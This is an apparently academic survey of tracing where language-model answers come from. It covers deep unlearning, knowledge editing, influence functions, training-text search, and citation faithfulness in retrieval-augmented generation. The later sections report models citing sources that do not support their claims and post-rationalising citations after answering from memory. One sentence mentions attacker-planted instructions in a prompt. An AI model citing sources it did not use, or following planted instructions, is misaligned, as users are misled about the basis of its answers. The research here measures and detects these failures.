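Unlearning aims to remove a particular fact from a model, for example because the fact is private. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that removing the fact alone may not be enough, because it may follow from other facts the model still stores. If a model no longer stores that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child but still stores that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce the removed one under the rules of the paper's dataset.

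They call a fact $k$ deeply unlearned if

$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U, \mathcal{R})$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of facts the model had, $U$ is the set it lost and $\mathcal{R}$ is a list of logical rules. $\Omega$ is the deductive closure, which contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them. A minimal deep unlearning set is a choice of $U$ from which nothing can be left out. In database terms, it breaks every witness for the target, and there can be several such sets. Forgetting either of the facts about Xavier would break the deduction in the example.

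To find a minimal set of facts to remove, Wu and colleagues list the combinations of facts that imply the target and remove a random fact from each combination that is still intact. They then do the same for each fact they removed, since the model could otherwise deduce that fact again. Finally, they restore any fact whose removal was unnecessary. Repeating this with different random choices gives different minimal sets.

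Researchers tested four unlearning methods on models trained on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing some facts from others. Recall measured how much a method had removed of the closest minimal set of facts that must go to prevent the target from being deduced. Accuracy measured how many of the other facts survived. The researchers unlearned 55 target facts one at a time, and no method averaged 80% on both measures. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the target, did best, with an average accuracy of 77% at 80% recall on Llama 2 7B. Removing only the target lowered accuracy only slightly.

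Wu and colleagues supplied the rules themselves, so their sets show what someone could deduce from the remaining facts rather than which facts the model uses. Later work draws more of this structure from the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) probes a model for related facts and has another model judge whether the target still follows from them. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, search for chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object, such as the parents that link Ron and Ginny Weasley as siblings. They then choose a minimum cut, which is the set of facts that breaks every chain they found while having the lowest total model confidence.

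The search also looks for names in the model's intermediate layers that do not appear in its written answers. In Gemma 4 31B, this raised the share of targets with at least one valid chain from 76% to 93%, so asking the model to list related facts would alone have missed some chains.

Wang and colleagues compared three choices of what to unlearn for 100 targets from the Harry Potter books. These are the results with gradient ascent:

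| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5-27B: chains weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: chains weakened | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.80 | 88.5% | 0.55 | 88.8% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 70.7% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.93 | 74.5% | 0.69 | 90.5% |

The score for weakened chains counts a chain as fully broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong. We can therefore conclude little from Gemma's perfect score, because the model also lost all its nearby answers and its score on a reasoning test fell to zero. Even unlearning only the targets weakened Qwen's chains by 0.80, perhaps because the damage spread to related facts or because some of the 100 targets belonged to one another's chains.

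### Circuit-Diff

The tests so far compare a model's answers before and after an edit. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, compare its attribution graphs instead, to find the internal features related to a fact. They worked with Gemma 2 2B and an existing cross-layer transcoder. For the Eiffel Tower, the method goes as follows:

1. Use MEMIT to change the tower's city from Paris to Rome.
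2. Build an attribution graph for the same prompt in the original and edited models, with the same transcoder, so that a feature has the same identity in both.
3. Compare each feature's activation in the two graphs. It has "appeared" if it is active only after the edit, and "disappeared" if it was active only before.
4. Run both models on control prompts about other subjects that share the original answer, such as other sights in Paris. Discard any feature that changed by no more than a threshold, set at the 99th percentile of the changes on these prompts.
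5. Rank the remaining features by how much their activation and their influence on the answer changed.

The filter in step 4 is essential. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the feature nodes in the edited graph counted as new before filtering and 14.0% afterwards. Of the nodes in the original graph, 27.2% counted as missing before filtering and 3.2% afterwards. The unfiltered shares imply that the edited graph has roughly 13 times as many nodes as the original. That is far more than one would expect from changing one landmark's city, so much of the difference probably comes from the transcoder's response to unfamiliar activations.

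Many of the top-ranked features made sense. For example, features for the Louvre and the French Revolution disappeared, and features for Roman legions and the papacy appeared. But at the layers where MEMIT writes, one feature ranked near the top in 12 of 25 edits on unrelated subjects. Friedman and Song suggest that it reflects the act of editing rather than any particular fact.

They then patched the selected features in the original model, to see whether activating the new ones would favour the new answer and suppressing the old ones would weaken the old answer. As a baseline, they patched equally many features with the most influence in the ordinary attribution graph. The table gives the change in the answer's logit, relative to the average logit, for the top 5% of features over 24 edits:

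| Test | Circuit-Diff | Influence baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Promote the new answer, unfiltered | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Promote the new answer, filtered | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Suppress the old answer, unfiltered | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Suppress the old answer, filtered | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Circuit-Diff was better at finding features that promote the new answer. The old answer matters more for provenance, because the model gave it before anyone intervened. On the old answer, Circuit-Diff did no better than reading the original graph, and it did worse with the filter. All these effect estimates are also optimistic, since Friedman and Song tried several patching strengths and reported the best for each set.

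The edit also makes the second graph less reliable. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, while it barely changed on control prompts. More of the influence on the new answer therefore came from the transcoder's reconstruction errors, and the graph may be missing part of the route to "Rome".

### Separating dependence from other explanations

A conclusion that stays the same after an edit may have another route, but the edit may also have missed the copy of the fact that the conclusion uses. A conclusion that moves may depend on the fact, or the edit may have damaged something else. Each possibility calls for its own control:

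| Result | Explanation to rule out | Control |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The edit changed only one wording | Ask for the edited fact in many wordings and contexts |
| No change | The edit did not reach the copy used in combined questions | Ask combined questions that are unlikely to have another route |
| No change | The model cannot combine the new facts | Check that it can do so when the prompt states them |
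| Change | The edit damaged related knowledge | Ask for other facts about the same subject, and the same kind of fact about other subjects |
| Change | Any edit of this size would have had the same effect | Edit an unrelated fact in the same layers |
| Change | The model repeats the inserted word | Choose an edit whose consequence is a different word |
| Change | Training taught the conclusion directly | Keep the conclusion out of the training documents |

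In the Dallas example, the safest fact to change would be the first, that Dallas is in Texas, because the edit would not contain the new answer. If the edit put Dallas in California, a model that used the state to find the capital should answer "Sacramento", as Haiku did after its state features were swapped. Repeating the experiment with Ohio and getting "Columbus" would make it less likely that the first result was an accident.

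That edit would test the record $l$, that Dallas is in Texas. To test $c$, the experimenter could change the stored capital of Texas to Lubbock and compare the model's answers for Dallas and Marfa. Text rarely mentions Marfa and Austin together, so the model probably has no shortcut between them. If the answer for Marfa changed to "Lubbock" and the answer for Dallas stayed "Austin", the edit must have reached the copy of the fact that combined questions use, and the best explanation would be that the model reached its Dallas answer by another route. If neither answer changed, the edit might have missed that copy, so the result would not show how the model answers for Dallas.

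The shortcut is harder to test this way because it is only a tendency to answer "Austin" when a prompt mentions Dallas and a capital, with no separate statement to edit. Training that tendency away would change the conclusion directly, regardless of what had supported it before.

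## Influence functions and the search for source documents

A model's tendency to answer "Austin" when a prompt mentions Dallas and a capital must have come from its training text. There are two main ways to look for the documents behind an answer. Influence functions, a contributive method, estimate how the answer would change if a document had been given more or less weight in training. Search methods look for a document that matches or supports the answer, which is closer to corroboration. Both look for documents rather than facts stored in the model, though their results are easy to misread as identifying stored facts.

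### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the idea from statistics. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures the error of a model with weights $\theta$ on an example $z$. Training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that give the lowest average loss, $\bar{L}$, over $n$ examples. Suppose one example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$. Training then has to minimise

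$$\bar{L}(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta)$$

Before the change, the examples pulled the weights in different directions and the pulls cancelled out. The extra weight adds a pull of $\epsilon \nabla L(z)$, so the weights shift by some amount $\Delta$ until everything balances again. For a small shift, the pull of the original examples changes by $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Balance requires $H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z) = 0$, which gives $\Delta = -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$. If $f$ is a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of "Austin", the effect on $f$ per unit of extra weight is

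$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Each part of the formula has its own job:

- $\nabla L(z)$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. It tends to be large when the model predicts $z$ badly, so surprising examples often have more influence.
- $H^{-1}$ accounts for the resistance of the other examples. It shrinks any shift that would make the model much worse at predicting them.
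- $\nabla f$ measures how sensitive the output is to each weight.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

Removing an example is the same as setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, so the predicted effect of removing it is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$.

Suppose a model with a single weight learns the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by minimising $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The best weight is 3, the Hessian is 1, and the influence of each number on the weight is $z - 3$. The number 5 has an influence of 2, so removing it should lower the average by 2/5, or 0.4. The true change is 0.5, because removing one example in five is not a small change. The number 3 has an influence of zero, yet in Lin and colleagues' example of the same average, {3} was the smallest witness. An example can therefore be sufficient for a result even when its exactly calculated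 influence is zero.

Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They retrained it without each of the 500 training images that had the most influence on one test image, removing one at a time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. The theory suits this classifier because its loss is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point.

### Approximations for large models

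The loss of a large neural network has no single lowest point, and developers usually stop training before reaching any minimum. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain that the Hessian $H$ may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. They replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is an approximation to $H$ with no negative curvature and $\lambda$ is a small number that discourages large shifts.

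With this replacement, the formula now estimates how the weights would respond to an extra example if the model had to stay close to its current weights and predictions. Retraining from scratch could give a different result. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss major reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit.

The matrix is also far too big to compute. Grosse and colleagues' largest model had 52 billion parameters, and the full matrix would have a row and a column for each. Their approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix mainly from two smaller ones, which summarise the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, that part would have 16 trillion entries if computed in full, while the two smaller matrices have 17 million in total. They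 also held the attention weights fixed, so they could have missed documents that affected facts stored in those weights.

Even with these shortcuts, the method requires a gradient for every document it searches. Computing gradients for a whole training set takes about as much computation as training the model, so Grosse and colleagues searched either samples of at least 10 million sequences or only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and answer. Documents outside the searched set get no score, however important they were.

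Consistent with the reversal curse, Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When they reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero. Documents that say "Austin is the capital of Texas" might therefore have little influence on a model's answer to "The capital of Texas is", even though they state the fact.

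### Whether influential documents state the fact

Akyürek and colleagues tested influence methods on facts in 2022. According to *TRAK* (2023), they fine-tuned a model on a set of abstracts and studied the facts it could recall only after this training, so the abstracts were the likely source. They compared TracIn, an influence method based on gradient similarity, with ordinary text search. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best results came from BM25, a search formula that does not use the model and ranks texts by the words they share with a question, giving rare words more weight.

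Early tests of this kind were also easier than they looked, because each question came with only about 300 distractors. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) repeated one of these tests in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using the method from *TRAK*. The method's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a sentence stating the fact always comes first, fell from 0.401 in that test to 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

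Chang and colleagues then developed a better influence method, TrackStar. It scales every gradient to the same length, so that long documents don't dominate, and gives less weight to patterns that many of the questions share. They tested it on 5,415 facts with an 8-billion-parameter model, searching all 365 million passages in the model's training set.

They measured success in two ways. The first was how often the top ten passages included one that stated the fact. The second, which they call a tail-patch, was how much the probability of the correct answer rose after one more training step on a retrieved passage, averaged over the top ten:

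| Method | Text searched | Fact stated in top ten | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Wikipedia sentences | 77.3% | 0.41 points |
| TrackStar | Wikipedia sentences | 49.6% | 0.90 points |
| BM25 | Whole training set | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | Whole training set | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found did more to raise the model's probability of the fact. Even Wikipedia sentences already known to state the fact raised that probability by only 0.52 points, less than TrackStar's passages did.

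TrackStar has an advantage on the tail-patch test because gradients from the finished model predict the effect of one more training step well. The test does not show which documents the model originally learned the fact from. If a model already gets a fact right, training it on another statement of that fact may change it little. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason TrackStar found fewer statements of the most common facts.

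Many influential passages supported a guess instead of stating the fact. The model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The shared first name may have helped the model guess an Ethiopian city. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a reasonable inference but doesn't state it. TrackStar's passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained on more text, but the two measures still differed even for the largest model.

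Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the model had needed the documents. They trained a model with the GPT-2 design on Wikipedia and identified the facts it had learned. They then trained another model after removing every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of those facts. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two.

Removing these sentences had a surprisingly small effect. Among 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3%. Of the roughly 660 facts the first model had learned, the second got 261 wrong and about 400 right. The filter probably missed some sentences, and because the questions were multiple choice, the second model could also have inferred some answers from general patterns. It even got some facts right that the first model had got wrong. For example, without sentences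 linking Warsaw to Poland, a model might be less likely to choose Warsaw over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed sentences, Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether influence functions could find sentences with both names among five million others. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences had both names, and a similar test on another collection of text reached 35%. With one of the three methods, 66% of the top sentences on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This apparently happened because scaling all gradients to the same length, which keeps long documents from dominating, gives too much weight to a single name in a short text.

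The models were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each only once. A sentence with one name could also have made an answer more likely, so a low score doesn't mean the other sentences were irrelevant. But an auditor trying to find where a model learned a fact would have to read many sentences that never state it.

### Documents that teach a procedure

Some influential documents teach a model how to use facts. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared 40 factual questions with 40 mathematical ones for each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

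For the factual questions, the top 500 documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Yet for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents elsewhere in the sample that contained the answer to at least one step, such as 7 − 4 = 3.

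The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show a method. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. The same documents also tended to influence other questions of the same type, even when the numbers differed, while most factual questions had their own sets of documents.

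In a database, the slope formula would belong to the query and the two points would be records. Training stores both procedures and facts in the same weights, and an influence score does not separate them. For the Dallas prompt, a document about the capitals of other states could have influence because it taught the model how to answer questions about capitals, even if it never mentioned Texas.

Ruis and colleagues consider another explanation, that the models relied on rare documents outside the sample, but think it unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Their models also wrote out the steps of each calculation, so the results are weak evidence about questions like the Dallas one, where a model combines two facts without writing out the steps.

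### OLMoTrace and matching text

Searching for matching text does not require gradients. Pang and colleagues also describe methods that put traceable markers into documents before training, but most models have no such markers, so a search must start from the model's output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a system that can search trillions of training tokens.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes OLMoTrace, which finds the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training text, then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them. It finds these matches quickly because it uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text. Doubling the text adds only about one step to a search of the index.

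An exact match proves that the words were in the training text, but it doesn't show that the model got them from there. Where-provenance would require a record of copying, which OLMoTrace does not have. A short answer such as "Austin" would match a huge number of documents, and a longer phrase such as "the capital of the state" could match one about a different place.

A true source can also fail to match. When researchers renamed the variables in pieces of code, each new name broke up the matching text. OLMoTrace did better than another method on pieces of 7 tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens its mean reciprocal rank was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the other method's.

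Matches may also be concentrated in parts of a response that matter less to its conclusion. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the OLMoTrace method to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B, an open model. Of the matching text, 86% was in the model's written reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. Decisions are short, so they have less text to match, but searching for exact matches would still reveal very little about them.

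### FakeWiki and its decoys

A search based on meaning can find a source that uses different words, but it can also pick a document that is merely on the same topic. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) presents FakeWiki, a benchmark for distinguishing true sources from documents that only share their topic. It contains 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things. Nine language models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on these articles, and they could not have learned the facts anywhere else because the subjects are invented.

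Li and colleagues wrote five short questions for each article and made three kinds of variant. Paraphrases keep the facts but change the wording. The second kind puts the facts needed to answer the questions into a new context. The third kind, "anti-documents", are decoys that keep the topic, the name and much of the wording but delete or alter those facts. For example, the decoy for an article about an imaginary bridge could describe the same bridge without naming the architect.

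Given a model's response, a method has to rank the articles that might support it. It succeeds if the original article or a valid variant is in the top ten. Li and colleagues compared eleven standard search methods with two of their own. SteerFuse combines text search with a comparison between the response and the activations that each article produces in the model. ScoringModel learns from examples to match responses with articles, with the decoys among its wrong answers, and Li and colleagues tested it on articles outside those examples. The table shows success rates averaged over the nine models:

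| How the question was put | Best standard search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| With many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly, or in several steps | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

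ScoringModel did best in every row, but it found the right article for fewer than one in five indirect questions. These questions are the most similar to the Dallas prompt, which describes Texas without naming it. Activations added little to SteerFuse, since about 96% of the gain from combining them with text search came from the text search.

The comparison did not include influence functions, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better. FakeWiki also defines the right source as the article behind the question, so a method gets credit for finding that article even if the model guessed the answer. Li and colleagues say that a high rank is evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim". Their method gives an auditor a useful short list of documents to read, but it does not establish that the model learned the answer from any of them.

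### A fact stated in 1,000 documents

Influence functions do make a causal claim, but it differs from the one that why-provenance makes:

| | Influence function | Why-provenance |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weight of one document in training, by a small amount | Which records are available, all or nothing |
| What it tests | How far the output would move | Whether a set of records is enough for the answer |
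| Result | A positive or negative number for each document | A collection of sets |
| What it points to | Documents the model saw in training | Records the query uses now |

Influence scores can be negative. For example, a page saying that Houston was once the capital of Texas could make a model less likely to answer "Austin". Why-provenance has no equivalent, because adding a record can't remove an answer from the result of a monotone query.

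The difference between a small change and a complete removal matters most when many documents state the same fact. Suppose 1,000 documents say that Austin is the capital of Texas, and the model has no other way to learn it. Suppose also that after training on $k$ of them, it gives "Austin" a probability of

$$P(k) = \frac{k}{k + 10}$$

The formula is invented, but it captures the idea that each new statement of a fact teaches the model less than the one before. With all 1,000 documents, the probability is 99.0%. The influence of one document is the slope of the curve at that point, about 0.001 percentage points. The table compares the real effect of removing documents with the sum of their influences:

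| Documents removed | Probability of "Austin" | Real loss | Loss predicted by adding influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.001 points | 0.001 points |
| 500 | 98.0% | 0.97 points | 0.49 points |
| 990 | 50.0% | 49.0 points | 0.97 points |
| 1,000 | 0% | 99.0 points | 0.98 points |

The influence function estimates the effect of each document almost exactly, but its estimate for all of them together is off by a factor of 100. Someone who looked only at the individual scores could conclude that the model hardly depended on this information, although it would have no answer without it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, also warns that removing a whole group of sentences can matter even when removing any one of them does not.

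Influence scores are small in practice. In Grosse and colleagues' units, a score of 1 means that one more copy of a document would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. They found that scores above 0.1 were rare, and no document scored above 1 for any of the eight prompts they plotted. They concluded that the model had learned these responses from many documents together.

We can also apply why-provenance to the 1,000 documents by treating each as a record and counting "Austin" as the answer if its probability is at least 50%. Any ten documents are then enough to produce that answer, so there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ minimal witnesses. A document becomes decisive only after we remove 990 others, so its responsibility is 1/991. This correctly describes how the answer depends on the documents, but it is useless as an explanation.

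The stored fact is separate from the documents that taught it to the model. If the model has one copy of the fact and no other route to the answer, that fact is the only minimal witness for the answer to "What is the capital of Texas?", and its responsibility is 1. The model can depend completely on this fact and hardly at all on any one document because the documents mattered during training and the model does not read them again when it answers. Deleting all 1,000 files after training would not change its answer, whereas deleting a database record changes the result of the next query that uses it.

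Editing separates stored facts from source documents even more clearly. If someone used ROME to change a model's stored capital of Texas to Lubbock, the model could answer "Lubbock", but a search of the training text would find no document that said so. Any passages with high influence would at most have made the word "Lubbock" easier to produce. The answer would still depend on the fact that the edit stored.

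## Citations and the use of sources in the prompt

A model can read a passage in its prompt while it answers, unlike a document from its training data. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer that cites them. A reader may take a citation to mean both that the passage supports the statement and that the model got the statement from it, but most tests of citations check only for support.

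### Whether a source supports a statement

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard for support called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement $s$ meets it if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to $P$, $s$", where $P$ is the source. The statement first has to make sense by itself, so if a chatbot says "he was 25 years old", the evaluator uses the conversation to work out that this means George Harrison's age when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A page with his date of birth and the album's release date then supports the statement, because a reader can calculate his age from the two dates. AIS does not test whether the page is accurate or whether the model used it.

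Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated this kind of test in a benchmark called ALCE. They used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text implies another. Let $\phi(C, s) = 1$ if the cited passages $C$ together imply the statement $s$, and 0 otherwise. Citation recall is the share of statements for which $\phi(C, s) = 1$. Citation precision is the share of citations that belong to a supported statement and are not irrelevant. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if

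$$\phi(\{c\}, s) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

In other words, it does not support the statement alone, and the other citations support the statement without it.

Citation recall checks whether the cited passages together are enough to support the statement, as judged by a natural language inference (NLI) model rather than the model that wrote the answer. Citation precision does not require every cited passage to be necessary. If two passages each state the fact, both count as relevant. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because people often cite redundant sources for important claims.

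The rule can also penalise a valid chain of reasoning. Suppose an answer says that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. It cites one passage placing Dallas in Texas, another naming Austin as the capital of Texas, and a third stating the whole conclusion. The first two together are a minimal witness, but the rule counts each as irrelevant because the third supports the answer on its own, so precision is only 1/3.

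Research systems that search the web and write long reports still sometimes cite sources that do not support their claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, with 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined systems in which several agents pass information to one another. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem was invented content for some agents and wrong citations for the coordinating agent.

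### Citations added after the fact

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) defines a citation as correct if the cited document supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also refer to a document that the system retrieved and that had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model might answer "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cite a page that contains this answer. It could produce the same text by taking the answer from the page or by using an answer already stored in its parameters and then finding a page that agrees. The paper calls the second case post-rationalisation.

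Some systems are designed to add citations after writing the answer. Gao and colleagues had an early version of ChatGPT answer without any passages, then searched for the passage that best matched each statement. The answers were nearly as accurate as those written with passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%, so the search often failed to find support. When the search does find support, the citation passes the support test even though the model wrote the statement without the passage.

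Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in a model that does see the passages by copying short phrases from its answers into other passages and asking again. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained for RAG. Among answers that repeated the phrase, 12% cited the altered passage if it was random, and 57% did if it was relevant but previously uncited.

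Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still in the prompt. When they made similar additions to relevant passages that the model had not cited, the same thing happened with 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set of web questions.

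Khan and Bhuyan also ran controls without the added words. These were essential for interpreting the results on passages that the model had already cited for something else. Without the added words, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages it already cited. With the added words, the figure was 79% to 90%, so this high rate is not evidence that the words caused the citations.

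Three search agents, which other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers, did no better. The experiment could probably have detected a difference of about seven percentage points. The agents could not run their own searches in this test, so the result might not hold when they are used normally.

A citation that moves does not show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read about Ledger in the article both times and then chosen a citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage did contain the words, so citing it could count as following instructions. The test is better evidence about how models choose citations than about where they get answers.

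Some evidence from inside a model suggests that these are separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model prompts such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", followed by a question about Uganda's capital, and compared them with prompts containing an unrelated fact. They measured whether the model favoured starting a citation or ending the sentence. The state at "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, apparently because it carried information about whether the document had mentioned the same country. The state at the answer itself was not among the most important.

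They conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering and rely on matching names. However, only one of their two kinds of document mentioned the country, so patching was likely to find name matching. A stricter comparison would use a document that mentions Uganda without giving its capital.

### Changing a value in the source

A more direct test of where an answer came from is to make the passages contradict the model's memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, and replaced it in every passage. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model then gave the new value, and from memory if it kept the original.

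They tested six models with up to 14 billion parameters. Memory supplied 1.2% of the answers in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 13.3% in the largest, with the highest rate, 15.7%, in Llama-3.1-8B. The rates depended on how far they moved the dates:

| Change in the date | Answers from memory, Qwen2.5-7B | Answers from memory, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
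| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is more likely to reject an obviously wrong date, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible claims. The largest model sometimes gave the altered date but added that it looked like an error. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise that model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

Small details of the method also affect the measured rate. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages' text but not their titles, so a model could still read 2016 in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" even when the year in the text was different. When they corrected this, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

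In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had citations, about the same share as for answers from the passages. A citation was therefore almost no help in telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

NLI models could not separate the two kinds of answer either. Abbas and colleagues say this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. That explanation fits ordinary use but not their experiment, where they had removed the original value from every passage. A perfect support test would have detected that the cited passage gave a different date, so the result shows that these NLI models miss altered dates. The Berlin example shows why even a perfect NLI model could not detect post-rationalisation.

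### How ContextCite works

ContextCite ignores the model's own citations. It is a context-attribution method, but instead of removing one passage at a time, it removes many sentences at once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use these steps:

1. Divide the supplied text into $d$ sentences and save the model's original answer.
2. Make a random selection of the sentences, keeping each with a probability of 1/2. Record it as a list $v$, with $v_i = 1$ if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is not.
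3. Measure the probability $f(v)$ that the model would give the original answer with only those sentences.
4. Repeat this for, say, 32 selections, and fit a linear model to the results:

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

5. Read each weight $w_i$ as the attribution score of sentence $i$.

The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This lets ContextCite work with fewer selections than there are sentences, as long as only a few sentences matter. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, it used 32 selections of a 98-sentence article. Two sentences had weights of 58.1 and 33.9, far above the others.

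Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. They measured how far the probability of the answer fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and checked whether the weights predicted the effects of removing random groups of sentences. With 32 selections, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity in meaning and removing one sentence at a time.

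When an attacker hid instructions in the text to change the answer, ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time. Llama was also better at judging whether its answers were correct when it saw only the highest-scoring sentences instead of the whole text.

### Two passages that state the same fact

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that a linear model will work poorly when several sentences contain the same information. A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose passages A and B both state the answer, and the model needs only one of them. The log-odds of the answer are 4 if it has either passage and −4 if it has neither. Now suppose instead that A and B are two premises and the model needs both, so the log-odds are 4 with both and −4 otherwise. If we fit the linear model to all four combinations without the LASSO penalty, we get:

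| Measure | Either passage is enough | The answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal witnesses | $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ | $\{A, B\}$ |
| Responsibility of each passage | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fall in log-odds after removing one passage | 0 | 8 |
| ContextCite weight of each passage | 4 | 4 |

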